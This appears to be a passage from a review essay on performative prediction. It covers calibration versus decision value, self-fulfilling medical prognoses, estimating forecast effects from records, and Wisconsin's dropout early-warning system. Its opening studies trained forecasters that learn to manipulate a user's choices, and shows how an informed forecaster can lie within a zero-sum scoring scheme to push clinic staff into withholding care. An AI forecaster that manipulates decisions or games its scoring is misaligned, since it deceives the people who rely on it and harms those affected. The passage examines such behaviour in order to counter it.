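Forecasts for actions the user doesn't take have weaker guarantees, because a forecaster gains nothing by lying about them but usually loses nothing either. An extreme enough lie is risky, since the rival can sometimes profit by making that action look attractive. To get honest forecasts for several actions, the user can choose at random among those they find acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the user to take a terrible action, so a clinic could compare two reasonable treatments without withholding care from anyone.

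Hudson also proves that, up to adjustments a forecaster can't influence, only zero-sum scores of this kind can give these guarantees without specifying which outcomes are good. An AI developer who trains a forecaster for accuracy in the usual way is therefore unlikely to give it the right incentives.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts, and the training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing that choice. With ordinary scoring, the forecasters became the most accurate on the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and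 the user's results kept improving.

A second experiment began with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the reward for influence. The results changed little when Hudson used squared error, more forecasters or a user who averaged the forecasts. The incentives can therefore work in training, but the simulated user is far simpler than a hospital or a financial market.

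The scheme's main weakness is that its proofs assume both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and says 0.5 for both actions, and the clinic averages the two forecasts. The ignorant forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 whatever the staff do. If the informed forecaster is honest, the staff give care and the informed forecaster scores 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. If the informed forecaster instead claims 0.05 with care, the average for care falls to 0.275, below the 0.3 for no care, so the staff withhold care and the informed forecaster scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The scheme again rewards choosing a predictable outcome, because only one forecaster can take advantage of it.

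Hudson responds by proposing two copies of one model, which have nearly the same knowledge. In the simulation, small random differences between the copies did not lead to dishonesty. But the proof also assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy predicts that the other will match any report it makes, its expected score is zero for every forecast, so the score gives it no incentive to report honestly.

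## Does a self-consistent forecast help those who act on it?

People value calibrated forecasts largely because they are safe to act on. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so it makes sense to carry one whenever p is at least 0.1. No forecaster knows the true chance of rain each day, but if the forecasts are calibrated, carrying an umbrella at forecasts of 0.1 or more is still the best rule based on the forecast alone.

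For the proof, let a(p) be the act with the lowest expected loss when the outcome has probability p, and let g be any other rule that chooses an act based on the forecast.

1. Among the cases with a forecast of p, the outcome happens in a share p of them, because the forecasts are calibrated.
2. The average loss of g in these cases is therefore p × ℓ(g(p), 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(g(p), 0).
3. Replacing g(p) with a(p) can't increase this number, because a(p) is the act that makes it smallest.
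4. The same holds for every value of p, so it holds on average over all cases.

This is a modest guarantee. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone who announces the average frequency of rain every morning is also calibrated, but because that forecast is the same every day, it can only support one decision.

According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), if a model is calibrated at every value it predicts, then treating the patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold is on average at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Some groups can still be worse off. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 0.2, and that half the patients with a forecast of 0.3 have a risk of 0.1 while the other half have a risk of 0.5. All of them get treatment, although those with a risk of 0.1 would be better off without it.

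### The step that fails

Step 2 assumes that the outcome happens in a share p of cases whatever people do. This is a safe assumption for rain, which umbrellas don't affect. When people's actions change the outcome, p is only the share that results from what they did after seeing the forecast, and calibration provides no information about how often the outcome would have happened if they had acted differently.

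Suppose the clinic's staff assign a loss of 1 to a death and 0.05 to care. With a forecast of 0.1, the formula in step 2 gives an expected loss of 0.95 with care and 0.9 without it, so it favours withholding care. The true expected loss with care is 0.35. Because the formula treats survival as fixed and care as only adding loss, it also favours withholding care at a forecast of 0.7, and staff who applied it consistently would never treat anyone. In practice they use the forecast as a sign of whom care will benefit, but calibration doesn't guarantee that it is.

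Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an old trial to estimate how patients would fare with a new model. They make a similar assumption, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, but only where the prediction can't influence the thing predicted. For example, whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what a model predicts from the X-ray. But doctors can make a pessimistic survival forecast correct if they give up on the patient because of it.

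### What stability is worth

Performatively calibrated forecasts have their own guarantee, Perdomo's Theorem 4.2. It compares a published predictor with a class of rivals, each of which gives a person with features x a forecast h(x). Suppose the published forecasts p pass the test p − 1/2 and, for every rival, the test h(x) − 1/2, all with tolerance ε. Then, on the outcomes that the published forecasts bring about, their average loss (p − y)²/2 is at most 2ε higher than any rival's. This makes the predictor performatively stable, up to 2ε.

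To prove this, write h − y as (h − p) + (p − y) and expand the square:

(h − y)²/2 − (p − y)²/2 = (h − p)²/2 + (h − p)(p − y).

The first term on the right is never negative. The second equals (h − 1/2)(p − y) − (p − 1/2)(p − y), and the tests keep the average of each product within ε of zero. The rival's average loss is therefore at least the published predictor's average loss minus 2ε.

Perdomo gives a longer argument that uses simulated outcomes and assumes that outcomes are yes or no. For squared error, this assumption is unnecessary because y² cancels in the subtraction.

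The equation also gives how much worse the rival forecast scores. If the clinic publishes 0.1 for everyone, a rival forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.45 on the resulting records, compared with 0.09 for the published forecast. The difference is (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.36. An analyst comparing the two on those records would decisively reject 0.7, although publishing it would save 60 more patients in every 100.

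Stability helps people whose own acts don't affect the outcome. An insurer who sets money aside for the clinic's patients can rely on the 0.1, because 10% of them will survive and nothing the insurer does will change that. All four steps of the umbrella proof then hold. Zezulka and Genin likewise say that forecasts of what will happen if everyone proceeds as usual are natural for gamblers and insurers but out of place at a hospital's admissions desk. The staff there need to know what would happen if they did something else.

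### A calibrated forecast with nearly the worst possible score

A stable predictor can do badly even by the forecaster's own standard of squared error. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a stable predictor is close to optimal under certain assumptions, but in general neither property implies the other. Perdomo's Theorem 5.1 shows how far apart they can be. It uses the same response function with which Perdomo shows why forecasts may need to be random:

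r(p) = p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher.

The forecaster publishes an even mixture of 0.5 and a number slightly above it. Like the school's mixture, this passes any given continuous test if the gap between the two numbers is small enough. But the forecasts are always about 0.5 and the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the squared error is always about 0.25. The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

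| Published forecast | Chance of the outcome | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| even mixture around 0.5 | about 0.50 | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Perdomo calls 0.25 the maximum error. Constant forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are slightly worse, at 0.2501, but this doesn't affect the argument. A forecaster could have made the error 25 times smaller by publishing 0 or 1.

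Publishing 0 or 1 is hardly dishonest, since each forecast is wrong by only 0.01, the same error as each number in the mixture. With a tolerance of 0.01, a forecaster could publish 1 for everyone and pass every test whose values lie between −1 and 1. Only a stricter tolerance pushes the forecasts back towards 0.5. In this example, removing the last 0.01 of calibration error multiplies the squared error by 25.

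The two better forecasts, 0 and 1, have the same squared error, however, so the forecaster can't use squared error to choose between them. If the outcome is graduation, 99% of students graduate after a forecast of 1, half after the mixture, and 1% after a forecast of 0. The theorem shows that a calibrated forecast can be inaccurate. The example also shows that an accurate forecast can lead to an outcome people don't want.

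### The clinic and the school compared

The two running examples show what self-consistency can cost the people whom the forecasts are about.

| Published forecasts | Tests passed | Who gets care or help | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: 0.1 for all | every bounded test | nobody | 10% |
| Clinic: 0.7 for all | every bounded test | everyone | 70% |
| School: 0.499 for a quarter, 0.5 for the rest | continuous tests, nearly | a quarter | 50% |
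| School: 0.499 for all | not even the average | everyone | 80% |

At the clinic, a self-consistent forecast can lead to either the best policy or the worst. At the school, it can't lead to the best policy, which is to help everyone. If every student gets help, 80% graduate, so self-consistent forecasts would have to average 0.8. But students get help only if their forecasts are below 0.5.

Stricter tests lower the school's graduation rate. If only the average forecast has to match the average outcome, the forecaster can give two thirds of the students a forecast just below 0.5 and the rest a forecast of 1. The students with the lower forecast then get help, and the average forecast and the graduation rate are both about 67%. This is the highest rate the average test allows, because helping more students would raise the graduation rate but lower the highest possible average forecast, so the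 two could no longer match. If the forecasts must pass every continuous test, the share of students who get help has to be close to a quarter, and the graduation rate falls to 50%.

Whether a 50% graduation rate is a loss depends on what the school did before. If nobody got help, the forecasts raised the rate from 40%. If counsellors used to help everyone, 30 fewer students in every 100 graduate because of the forecasts, though the forecasts also freed three quarters of the counsellors' time. Likewise, the clinic's forecast of 0.1 changes nothing if staff never gave care, but does serious harm if they always did.

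### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies in medicine

This comparison with past practice is central to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), which examines when a medical prediction model harms patients without scoring any worse on the usual checks.

Their setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature of the patient. Before they had the model, doctors ignored the feature and treated either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and some patients fall on each side of it. The mix of patients stays the same.

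The usual check is discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Its standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

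Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to give it to everyone decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it gives patients with slow-growing tumours a better chance of surviving. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

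Suppose the patients are half slow and half fast, with these invented survival rates.

| | Share surviving, everyone treated | Share surviving, only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ten more patients in every 100 die, yet the AUC improves because the group forecast to do worse now does even worse. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would count this as a success.

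When the outcome is a good one, the new policy harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that was helping them or gives them one that hurts them. These conditions don't depend on how well the model predicted past outcomes. If the treatment makes the good outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. So if a hospital used to give everyone a beneficial therapy and now reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the new policy is always harmful, and the AUC is at least as high as before.

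A district that monitored only the AUC might make the opposite mistake and scrap a system that helps students. Suppose half of a school's students have poor attendance and a 0.4 chance of graduating without help, or 0.8 with it. The other half have a 0.9 chance without help. If the school goes from helping nobody to helping the first half, the dropout rate falls from 35% to 15%, but the AUC also falls, from 0.77 to 0.60, because the two groups' chances of graduating are now closer.

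Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme assumptions. For some of these models, AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations use no patient data, so they don't show how often such models occur in practice.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites medical research in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions directly affected survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors use a model to exclude patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Those patients then do worse because they are excluded. If ECMO improved enough to save them, nobody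 would notice, because none of them would receive it.

Some forecasts prevent doctors from learning even when they cause no extra deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose care never kills anyone at the clinic. When staff withhold it because of a forecast of 0.1, 90 of every 100 patients die. The forecast is transformative for the 60 who would have lived with care and operative for the 30 who would have died anyway, but all 90 deaths look the same in the clinic's records.

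*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial remedy, giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only if there are enough other outcomes to train on. If every patient with a poor forecast goes without care, the clinic has no data on how such patients fare when treated.

### Models that stay calibrated after deployment

A calibration check would have caught the radiotherapy mistake. The model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survived after the change. Still, a hospital shouldn't keep a model just because it passes checks of both discrimination and calibration before and after deployment.

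Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is of little use if it is calibrated on past records and stays calibrated after deployment. In their setting, this happens only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The change in a group's survival equals the change in the share treated times the effect of the treatment. If the model stays calibrated, survival hasn't changed, so one of those two factors must be zero.

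The proof relies on the single yes-or-no feature, but part of the conclusion holds for any number of features. If the model is calibrated on past records, its average forecast equals the average outcome before deployment. If it is still calibrated in use and the mix of patients hasn't changed, the average outcome after deployment equals that same average forecast, so the overall survival rate is unchanged. Some groups could still have gained, but only if losses in other groups offset those gains.

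"Useless" is too strong, however, because the result covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy had done nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours, withdrawing it would have left survival unchanged and spared them the side effects, which is what the hospital wanted.

The result doesn't cover performatively calibrated forecasts in general. Those forecasts need to match outcomes only after publication, so they can do great good or great harm. If the clinic used to treat nobody, a forecast of 0.7 doesn't fit the old records, but it comes true once published and saves 60 patients in every 100. If the clinic used to treat everyone, a forecast of 0.1 also doesn't fit the old records and comes true once published, but it leads to 60 more deaths in every 100 patients.

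Retraining can turn the first kind of failure into the second. Suppose the hospital notices that its radiotherapy model is too optimistic about fast-growing tumours and refits it to the new records. The model now predicts 0.6 and 0.2, which are exactly right as long as the policy continues. The prediction error that could have alerted the hospital is gone, but the policy still causes ten extra deaths. Zezulka and Genin point out that some failures are easier to notice than others. If doctors send home patients with a falsely low predicted risk, the unexpected deaths will alert them. But if caseworkers deny training to people with a high predicted risk of unemployment, the resulting unemployment looks like proof that nothing could have helped.

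Traditional advice about the ethics of prediction doesn't cover this problem well. Zezulka and Genin discuss a long line of philosophers who hold that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong. A forecaster following that advice would worry about overestimating or underestimating risks, but would have no reason to worry about a forecast that comes true, even though here that forecast may be the one that causes the harm.

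Asking which past treatments influenced a forecast only partly solves the problem, because users may guess wrong. In the simulations in *2-Step Agent*, some users benefit from such forecasts, but a single false belief about the past can leave a perfectly rational user worse off than with no forecast.

### What a defender can reply

The best argument for self-consistency is that people stop trusting forecasts that keep turning out wrong. Suppose the school publishes 0.499 for everyone so that everyone gets help, and 80% graduate. After a few years the counsellors notice that students with low forecasts usually do well. They might reasonably decide that these students can manage alone and stop helping them, and the graduation rate would fall to 40%. People have no such reason to reinterpret forecasts that come true. Perdomo similarly describes calibrated forecasts as an honest signal of the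 outcome.

This argument shows that forecasts must be true in some sense to stay useful, but not that they must be self-consistent single numbers. The counsellors went wrong because they didn't know that the 80% depended on their help. They would have known this from a response model that gives 0.8 with help and 0.4 without, and experience would keep confirming the 0.8. The more trustworthy the clinic's forecast of 0.1 seems, the less likely anyone is to try giving care.

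A defender can also treat self-consistency as a minimum requirement and choose among the forecasts that meet it. At the clinic, this means publishing 0.7, which is as honest as the other self-consistent forecasts and saves the most lives. Forecasters have to make such a choice deliberately, because an algorithm designed only for calibration may produce any calibrated forecasts, regardless of how many patients survive. If K29 used only the average test at the clinic, it would switch between forecasts of 1 and 0, and a quarter of patients would get care. The average forecast and the survival rate would both be 0.25.

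Choosing among self-consistent forecasts helps only if a good one exists. The school has no exact one, and the approximate ones all lead to about 50% if they must pass every continuous test. The clinic has a good one only because survival with care happens to be above the staff's threshold for giving care. For a sicker group, care might raise survival from 0.1 to 0.4. If 0.4 is below the threshold, forecasting it would lead the staff to withhold care, which would make the forecast false. The only self-consistent single-number forecast would be 0.1, and these patients would not get the care that would help them.

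The forecaster could get them care by publishing 0.5. Defenders of self-consistency have a serious objection. The staff chose the threshold and may have had good reasons for it, such as a shortage of beds, so a forecaster who exaggerates to get round it takes a decision that belongs to someone else. Misstating risks may also stop working before long. Once the caseworkers in Zezulka and Genin's employment office suspect that forecasters are understating women's risks, they start reserving places for people with a low predicted risk, who are more often men. The forecasters therefore fail to narrow the gap between men and women, which was why they understated the risks.

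### Who should choose

Even if steering is objectionable, the clinic's forecaster has no neutral option. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 would each come true if published, and the choice between them decides whether patients get care. The school's forecaster has no neutral option either, because using a mixture of forecasts rations help.

When everyone agrees on the goal, the forecaster can reasonably follow a public rule, such as publishing the self-consistent forecast with the highest survival rate. Nobody is deceived, because the forecast is true and the reason for choosing it is known. But any such rule favors one side if people disagree about the goal, as the hawks and doves do about training places. The choice then belongs to whoever is responsible for the policy, such as a hospital's managers or an elected school board.

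The clinic's managers can't choose sensibly between 0.1 and 0.7 from a list of self-consistent forecasts alone. They also have to know that the 0.7 depends on giving care and the 0.1 on withholding it. Once they know that, they can tell the staff to give care, and it no longer matters whether the forecast is above or below 0.5.

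## Can the effect of a forecast be measured, and does it stay within the outcome?

Hospital managers can run a trial to measure the effect of care. Most institutions have only records of people's features, the forecasts made about them and their outcomes. Even millions of these records may not be enough to tell whether the forecasts changed any outcomes.

### Why records can hide the effect

Suppose a school gives a low forecast to every student with poor attendance and a high one to every student with good attendance, and staff help only the students with low forecasts. The resulting graduation rates would look the same whether the help makes a large difference to students with poor attendance or no difference to anyone.

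| Attendance | Forecast | In the records? | Graduation rate if help works | Graduation rate if help does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | low, so help | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poor | high, so no help | no | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Good | low, so help | no | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Good | high, so no help | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last two columns differ only in the middle rows, and the school has no students in those rows. More records would make the 0.80 and the 0.90 more precise, but the school still couldn't tell whether help works. If it does, ending the programme would mean 40 fewer graduates for every 100 students with poor attendance.

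Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. Their causal model describes outcome performativity. If the forecast is a fixed function f of the features x, then r(x, f(x)) depends only on x. A function of x that gives the forecast no effect can therefore fit the records exactly as well as the true response function r.

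Records that leave out the forecasts are even worse. Suppose raising a forecast by one unit raises the outcome by α, and an analyst learns to predict outcomes from features alone while an old predictor is in use. When a new predictor replaces it, the analyst's mean squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If α is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues complain that benchmark datasets rarely include the forecasts that people received.

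### When past data are enough

Their method, "predicting from predictions", trains an ordinary model to predict the outcome from both the features and the forecast. The analyst then enters the forecasts a new predictor would make to get the expected outcomes. They give three conditions under which this works with unlimited data.

The most reliable way to measure a forecast's effect is to use randomness in the old forecasts. If the school had given high forecasts to 100 randomly chosen students with poor attendance, about 40 of them would have graduated if help works and about 80 if it does nothing. This method places no restriction on the response function, but it covers only forecasts that people with the same features sometimes received. The randomness can be there for another reason, such as noise added to protect privacy. It can also come from the staff, for example if the school randomly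 assigns students to counsellors with different thresholds.

Past data can also be enough when the forecast takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Suppose students with attendance below 85% get the high-risk label. Students at 84.9% and 85.1% are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates between them is probably an effect of the label. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only near the cut-off. To extend it to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the effects are separable, meaning that a given change in the forecast adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

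That assumes a lot about a school. In the table, help adds 0.40 for students with poor attendance and 0.02 for the others. If help added the same amount for every student, a school that wanted as many graduates as possible would have no reason to choose one student over another.

The remaining condition is that the old predictor is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose a feature x affects the outcome linearly, but the forecast is x². If the recorded outcomes follow 0.2x + 0.3x², the x² term must come from the forecast, so each unit of forecast adds 0.3 to the outcome. This also requires the effects to be separable and the analyst to know that the direct relation is linear. If that relation could be curved, the same records could arise even if the forecast had no effect.

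Self-consistent forecasts break this condition. If the outcome averages g(x) + αf(x) and every forecast comes true, then f(x) = g(x) + αf(x), so f(x) = g(x)/(1 − α). The forecast is then a multiple of the direct relation g and no more complicated than g. A forecaster who succeeds by the standard of the first view therefore makes it harder to learn how the forecasts affect outcomes.

### How the method did in simulations

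Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census records of 195,665 people in California, using real features such as age and occupation but simulating the effects of the forecasts. They trained one predictor on real incomes and another on randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two made very different forecasts. They then checked whether a model fitted to data from the first predictor would still be accurate when the second made the forecasts.

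The effect of a forecast could not be measured when the old forecasts were a fixed linear function of the features. In the fitted model, the forecast accounted for the whole outcome, because the forecast alone could reproduce it. With α at 0.5, the paper's formulas imply twice the systematic error of a model that ignored the forecasts. Adding the forecast as an input can therefore make predictions worse when none of the conditions holds.

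The method worked when Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added random noise to the old forecasts, rounded them to four values, or let the old predictor use squares and products of the features. In each case, the fitted model was about as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new predictor. Very little noise was needed with 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, the error grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones, so they advise changing a predictor gradually.

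They also deliberately fitted an overly simple model to three datasets in which the outcome sometimes copied a yes-or-no forecast. Including the forecast still improved accuracy unless its effect was very weak. These results are encouraging about the statistics, but the effects were simulated, and the main experiments were designed to make them separable. It is usually harder to establish whether a real school or lender meets the conditions.

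### Testing with random forecasts

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose deliberately randomizing forecasts before anyone trains or deploys a model. A fair coin toss decides whether each person gets a yes or a no forecast. Once the outcomes are known, the tester uses a chi-squared test to check whether they differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% significance level, the test gives a false alarm in about one in twenty cases where the forecast has no effect.

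If the good outcome has probability a in one group and b in the other, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b) / (2(a − b)²).

At the school from earlier sections, where a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, this gives 12 students per group. For probabilities of 0.75 and 0.70, it gives 613 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. With 100 people per group and outcomes near 50%, that region includes every difference below about 14 percentage points.

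These group sizes are too small for planning a study. The formula gives the size at which the expected difference just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many people, or about 1,250 per group for the five-point difference.

The test also assumes that the effect is similar for everyone. In the earlier tutoring example, each decision suited only the students weak in one subject, and half of all students did well under each decision. Random assignment would show no difference between the groups, however many students took part. A tester could find the effect by comparing students with the same weak subject, but would have to think of doing so. A positive result is therefore good evidence that forecasts matter, but a negative result may only mean that opposite effects cancelled out.

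Gower-Winter and Krempl compared their test with an earlier method that monitors whether a model in use still identifies as many of the positive cases as before. They simulated a setting in which only wrong forecasts change outcomes. An accurate model makes few mistakes, so monitoring has little to detect, whereas the coin-toss forecasts in their test are wrong about half the time. Their test was more reliable with a tenth of the data. They had to rebuild the earlier method from a written description, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

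A real example uses data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items on its page at random. The example treats the left or right position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

| Sample size | Effect detected, men's data | Effect detected, women's data |
|---|---|---|
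| 1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 2% |

The effect in the men's data was tiny, and well under 1% of displays led to a click. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the displays without clicks, so that half the remaining cases had one, they detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000. A retailer would still need more than 50,000 displays to collect the 500 clicks in such a sample. The data are a fair test of the statistics, but they provide little evidence about how often real forecasts change outcomes, because a position on a page is not a prediction about the shopper.

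### What each approach costs

| Approach | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from records | past forecasts, with randomness, a cut-off or a known form of effect | may rest on an assumption the records can't confirm |
| Random forecasts before deployment | people who receive arbitrary forecasts | can harm those people, and opposite effects can cancel |
| Monitoring after deployment | a model in use and its earlier accuracy | other changes can look like an effect of the forecasts |

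When forecasts decide something important, as they do at the clinic, randomizing them is as hard to justify as randomizing treatment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations stop lenders from setting interest rates at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl reply that a small test may do less harm than deploying a model whose effects nobody has examined. That seems right if the only alternative is to deploy the model untested, but a clinic that already gives everyone care can do better by continuing to do so.

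Measuring a smaller effect means that more students fail to graduate, because the number who must go without help grows faster than the loss per student shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 40 points at the school, about 24 students have to go without help, and around 9 fewer of them graduate than if everyone had been helped. For the same chance of detecting the five-point difference, about 1,250 students have to go without help, and about 63 fewer graduate.

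Labels can also hurt students in ways that graduation rates don't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student objected that calling children "high risk" labels them before they have had a chance. A random label would not even be based on the child's record, as that one was.

A school can avoid false labels by publishing honest forecasts and randomising the help instead. If it has counsellors for only a quarter of its students, a lottery leaves no more students without help than any other way of choosing who gets it. But some of the students who need help most will miss out. A school that won't accept this could hold the lottery only among borderline cases, but it would then learn only about those students.

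### What happened in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income, to estimate each student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first.

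Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students who received forecasts in eighth grade. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Around 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and under 70% of high-risk students.

However, the forecasts were badly calibrated and consistently too low. White students with a forecast of about 0.35 and non-White students with a forecast of about 0.6 graduated at the same rate, 80%. Counsellors who started with the lowest forecasts would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate.

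Although a successful warning system should produce forecasts that prove too pessimistic, the measured effect is about 5 percentage points, far too small for counsellors' help to explain the 45-point gap for those White students.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect with a regression discontinuity design. The department labelled a student high risk if the forecast plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. The researchers compared students within 0.01 of that cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Students just above and below the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, as one would expect if they fell on either side by chance.

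| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates point towards a benefit, but neither rules out zero effect. The high-risk estimate also depends on the width of the window used to select students near the cut-off. It is 5.7 points with half the original width and 2.4 points with double, although all these figures are within the margin of error.

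A database of 215,000 students holds little information about the effect, because only students near the cut-off are useful for estimating it. The width of the interval implies that the study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a high-risk label only if that effect was about 10 points or more. If the department had assigned the label to the same 1,888 students by coin toss, the study would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

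Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions, training one model on the students' features and another on those features plus the system's forecasts and labels. Similar students in different years could get different forecasts because the department retrained its predictor every year. The two models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863 and a squared error of 0.052 for both.

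This is weak evidence that the forecasts did nothing. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the variation between years may not have been random enough. Even under ideal conditions, the test could have missed a real effect. Suppose the department had given the high-risk label to a random 11% of students, the share who actually received it, and each had gained five points. Knowing the labels would then reduce the squared error by about 0.0002, well within the reported margin of error of 0.002.

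The discontinuity estimate covers only the effect of labeling a borderline student. To measure the effect of a whole warning system, researchers have assigned systems to schools at random, which avoids labeling individual students arbitrarily. A trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow ninth-graders to graduation.

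Even if helping at-risk students works, Wisconsin may not need individual forecasts to decide whom to help. Perdomo and colleagues trained a model using only information about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% when the model also used individual features. If help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student at substantial risk, both groups gain equally. The study's estimates for subgroups are too imprecise to confirm that these students would benefit equally.

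### When people change their features

All of these measurements assume that forecasts don't affect the recorded features, x. A student who attends more often after a warning doesn't violate this assumption, because x was recorded before the forecast was made. The better attendance is part of how the warning affects graduation. The assumption fails when people change x beforehand because they know how the predictor will use it.

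In the earlier example, families buy books because a predictor uses the number they own. Suppose half of families own many books and their children graduate at a rate of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the rest. Half of the families with few books then buy more. If the books don't affect graduation, the rate in homes with many books falls to (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7)/0.75, or about 0.83. The old forecast of 0.9 is now too high, even though no student's chances have changed.

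K29 is still calibrated while it is learning, but the guarantee for its final predictor is less secure. That guarantee would hold if each family reacted only to the rule in use for its own child. But K29 changes its rule after every case, and families are more likely to react to what they have heard about earlier cases. If the final forecasts pass the required tests on the changed records, they are still performatively stable, because the proof uses only algebra on those records.

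A response model does worse. If the books are only for show, its probabilities become wrong, as in the example. If the books help children graduate, the probabilities can stay right, but each decision rule produces a different mix of homes, so the model can rank the rules wrongly, as happened at the clinic where offering care attracted frail patients.

A stable predictor may not exist. The standard theory of strategic behaviour assumes that everyone changes their features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under this assumption and natural conditions, retraining leads to a stable predictor, but that no stable predictor exists if any positive share of people don't behave strategically. Models in which people respond less precisely give more robust results.

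### When one person's forecast affects another

Suppose the school has 400 students and enough counsellors to help 100 of them. In a small test, students with a low forecast get help and 80% of them graduate, while only 40% of the others do. The school concludes that low forecasts are good for students and gives one to everybody. Counsellors can still help only 100 students, so the graduation rate is 50% instead of the 80% seen in the test.

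The response model still holds if we treat the help, rather than the forecast, as the decision. A student's chance is still 0.8 with help and 0.4 without, whoever else gets help. The three-step proof of omniprediction also works if the school uses the model to pick the best rule its resources allow and compares it only with other rules they allow. This approach fails if helping one student changes the chance of another who isn't helped, for example because they are friends.

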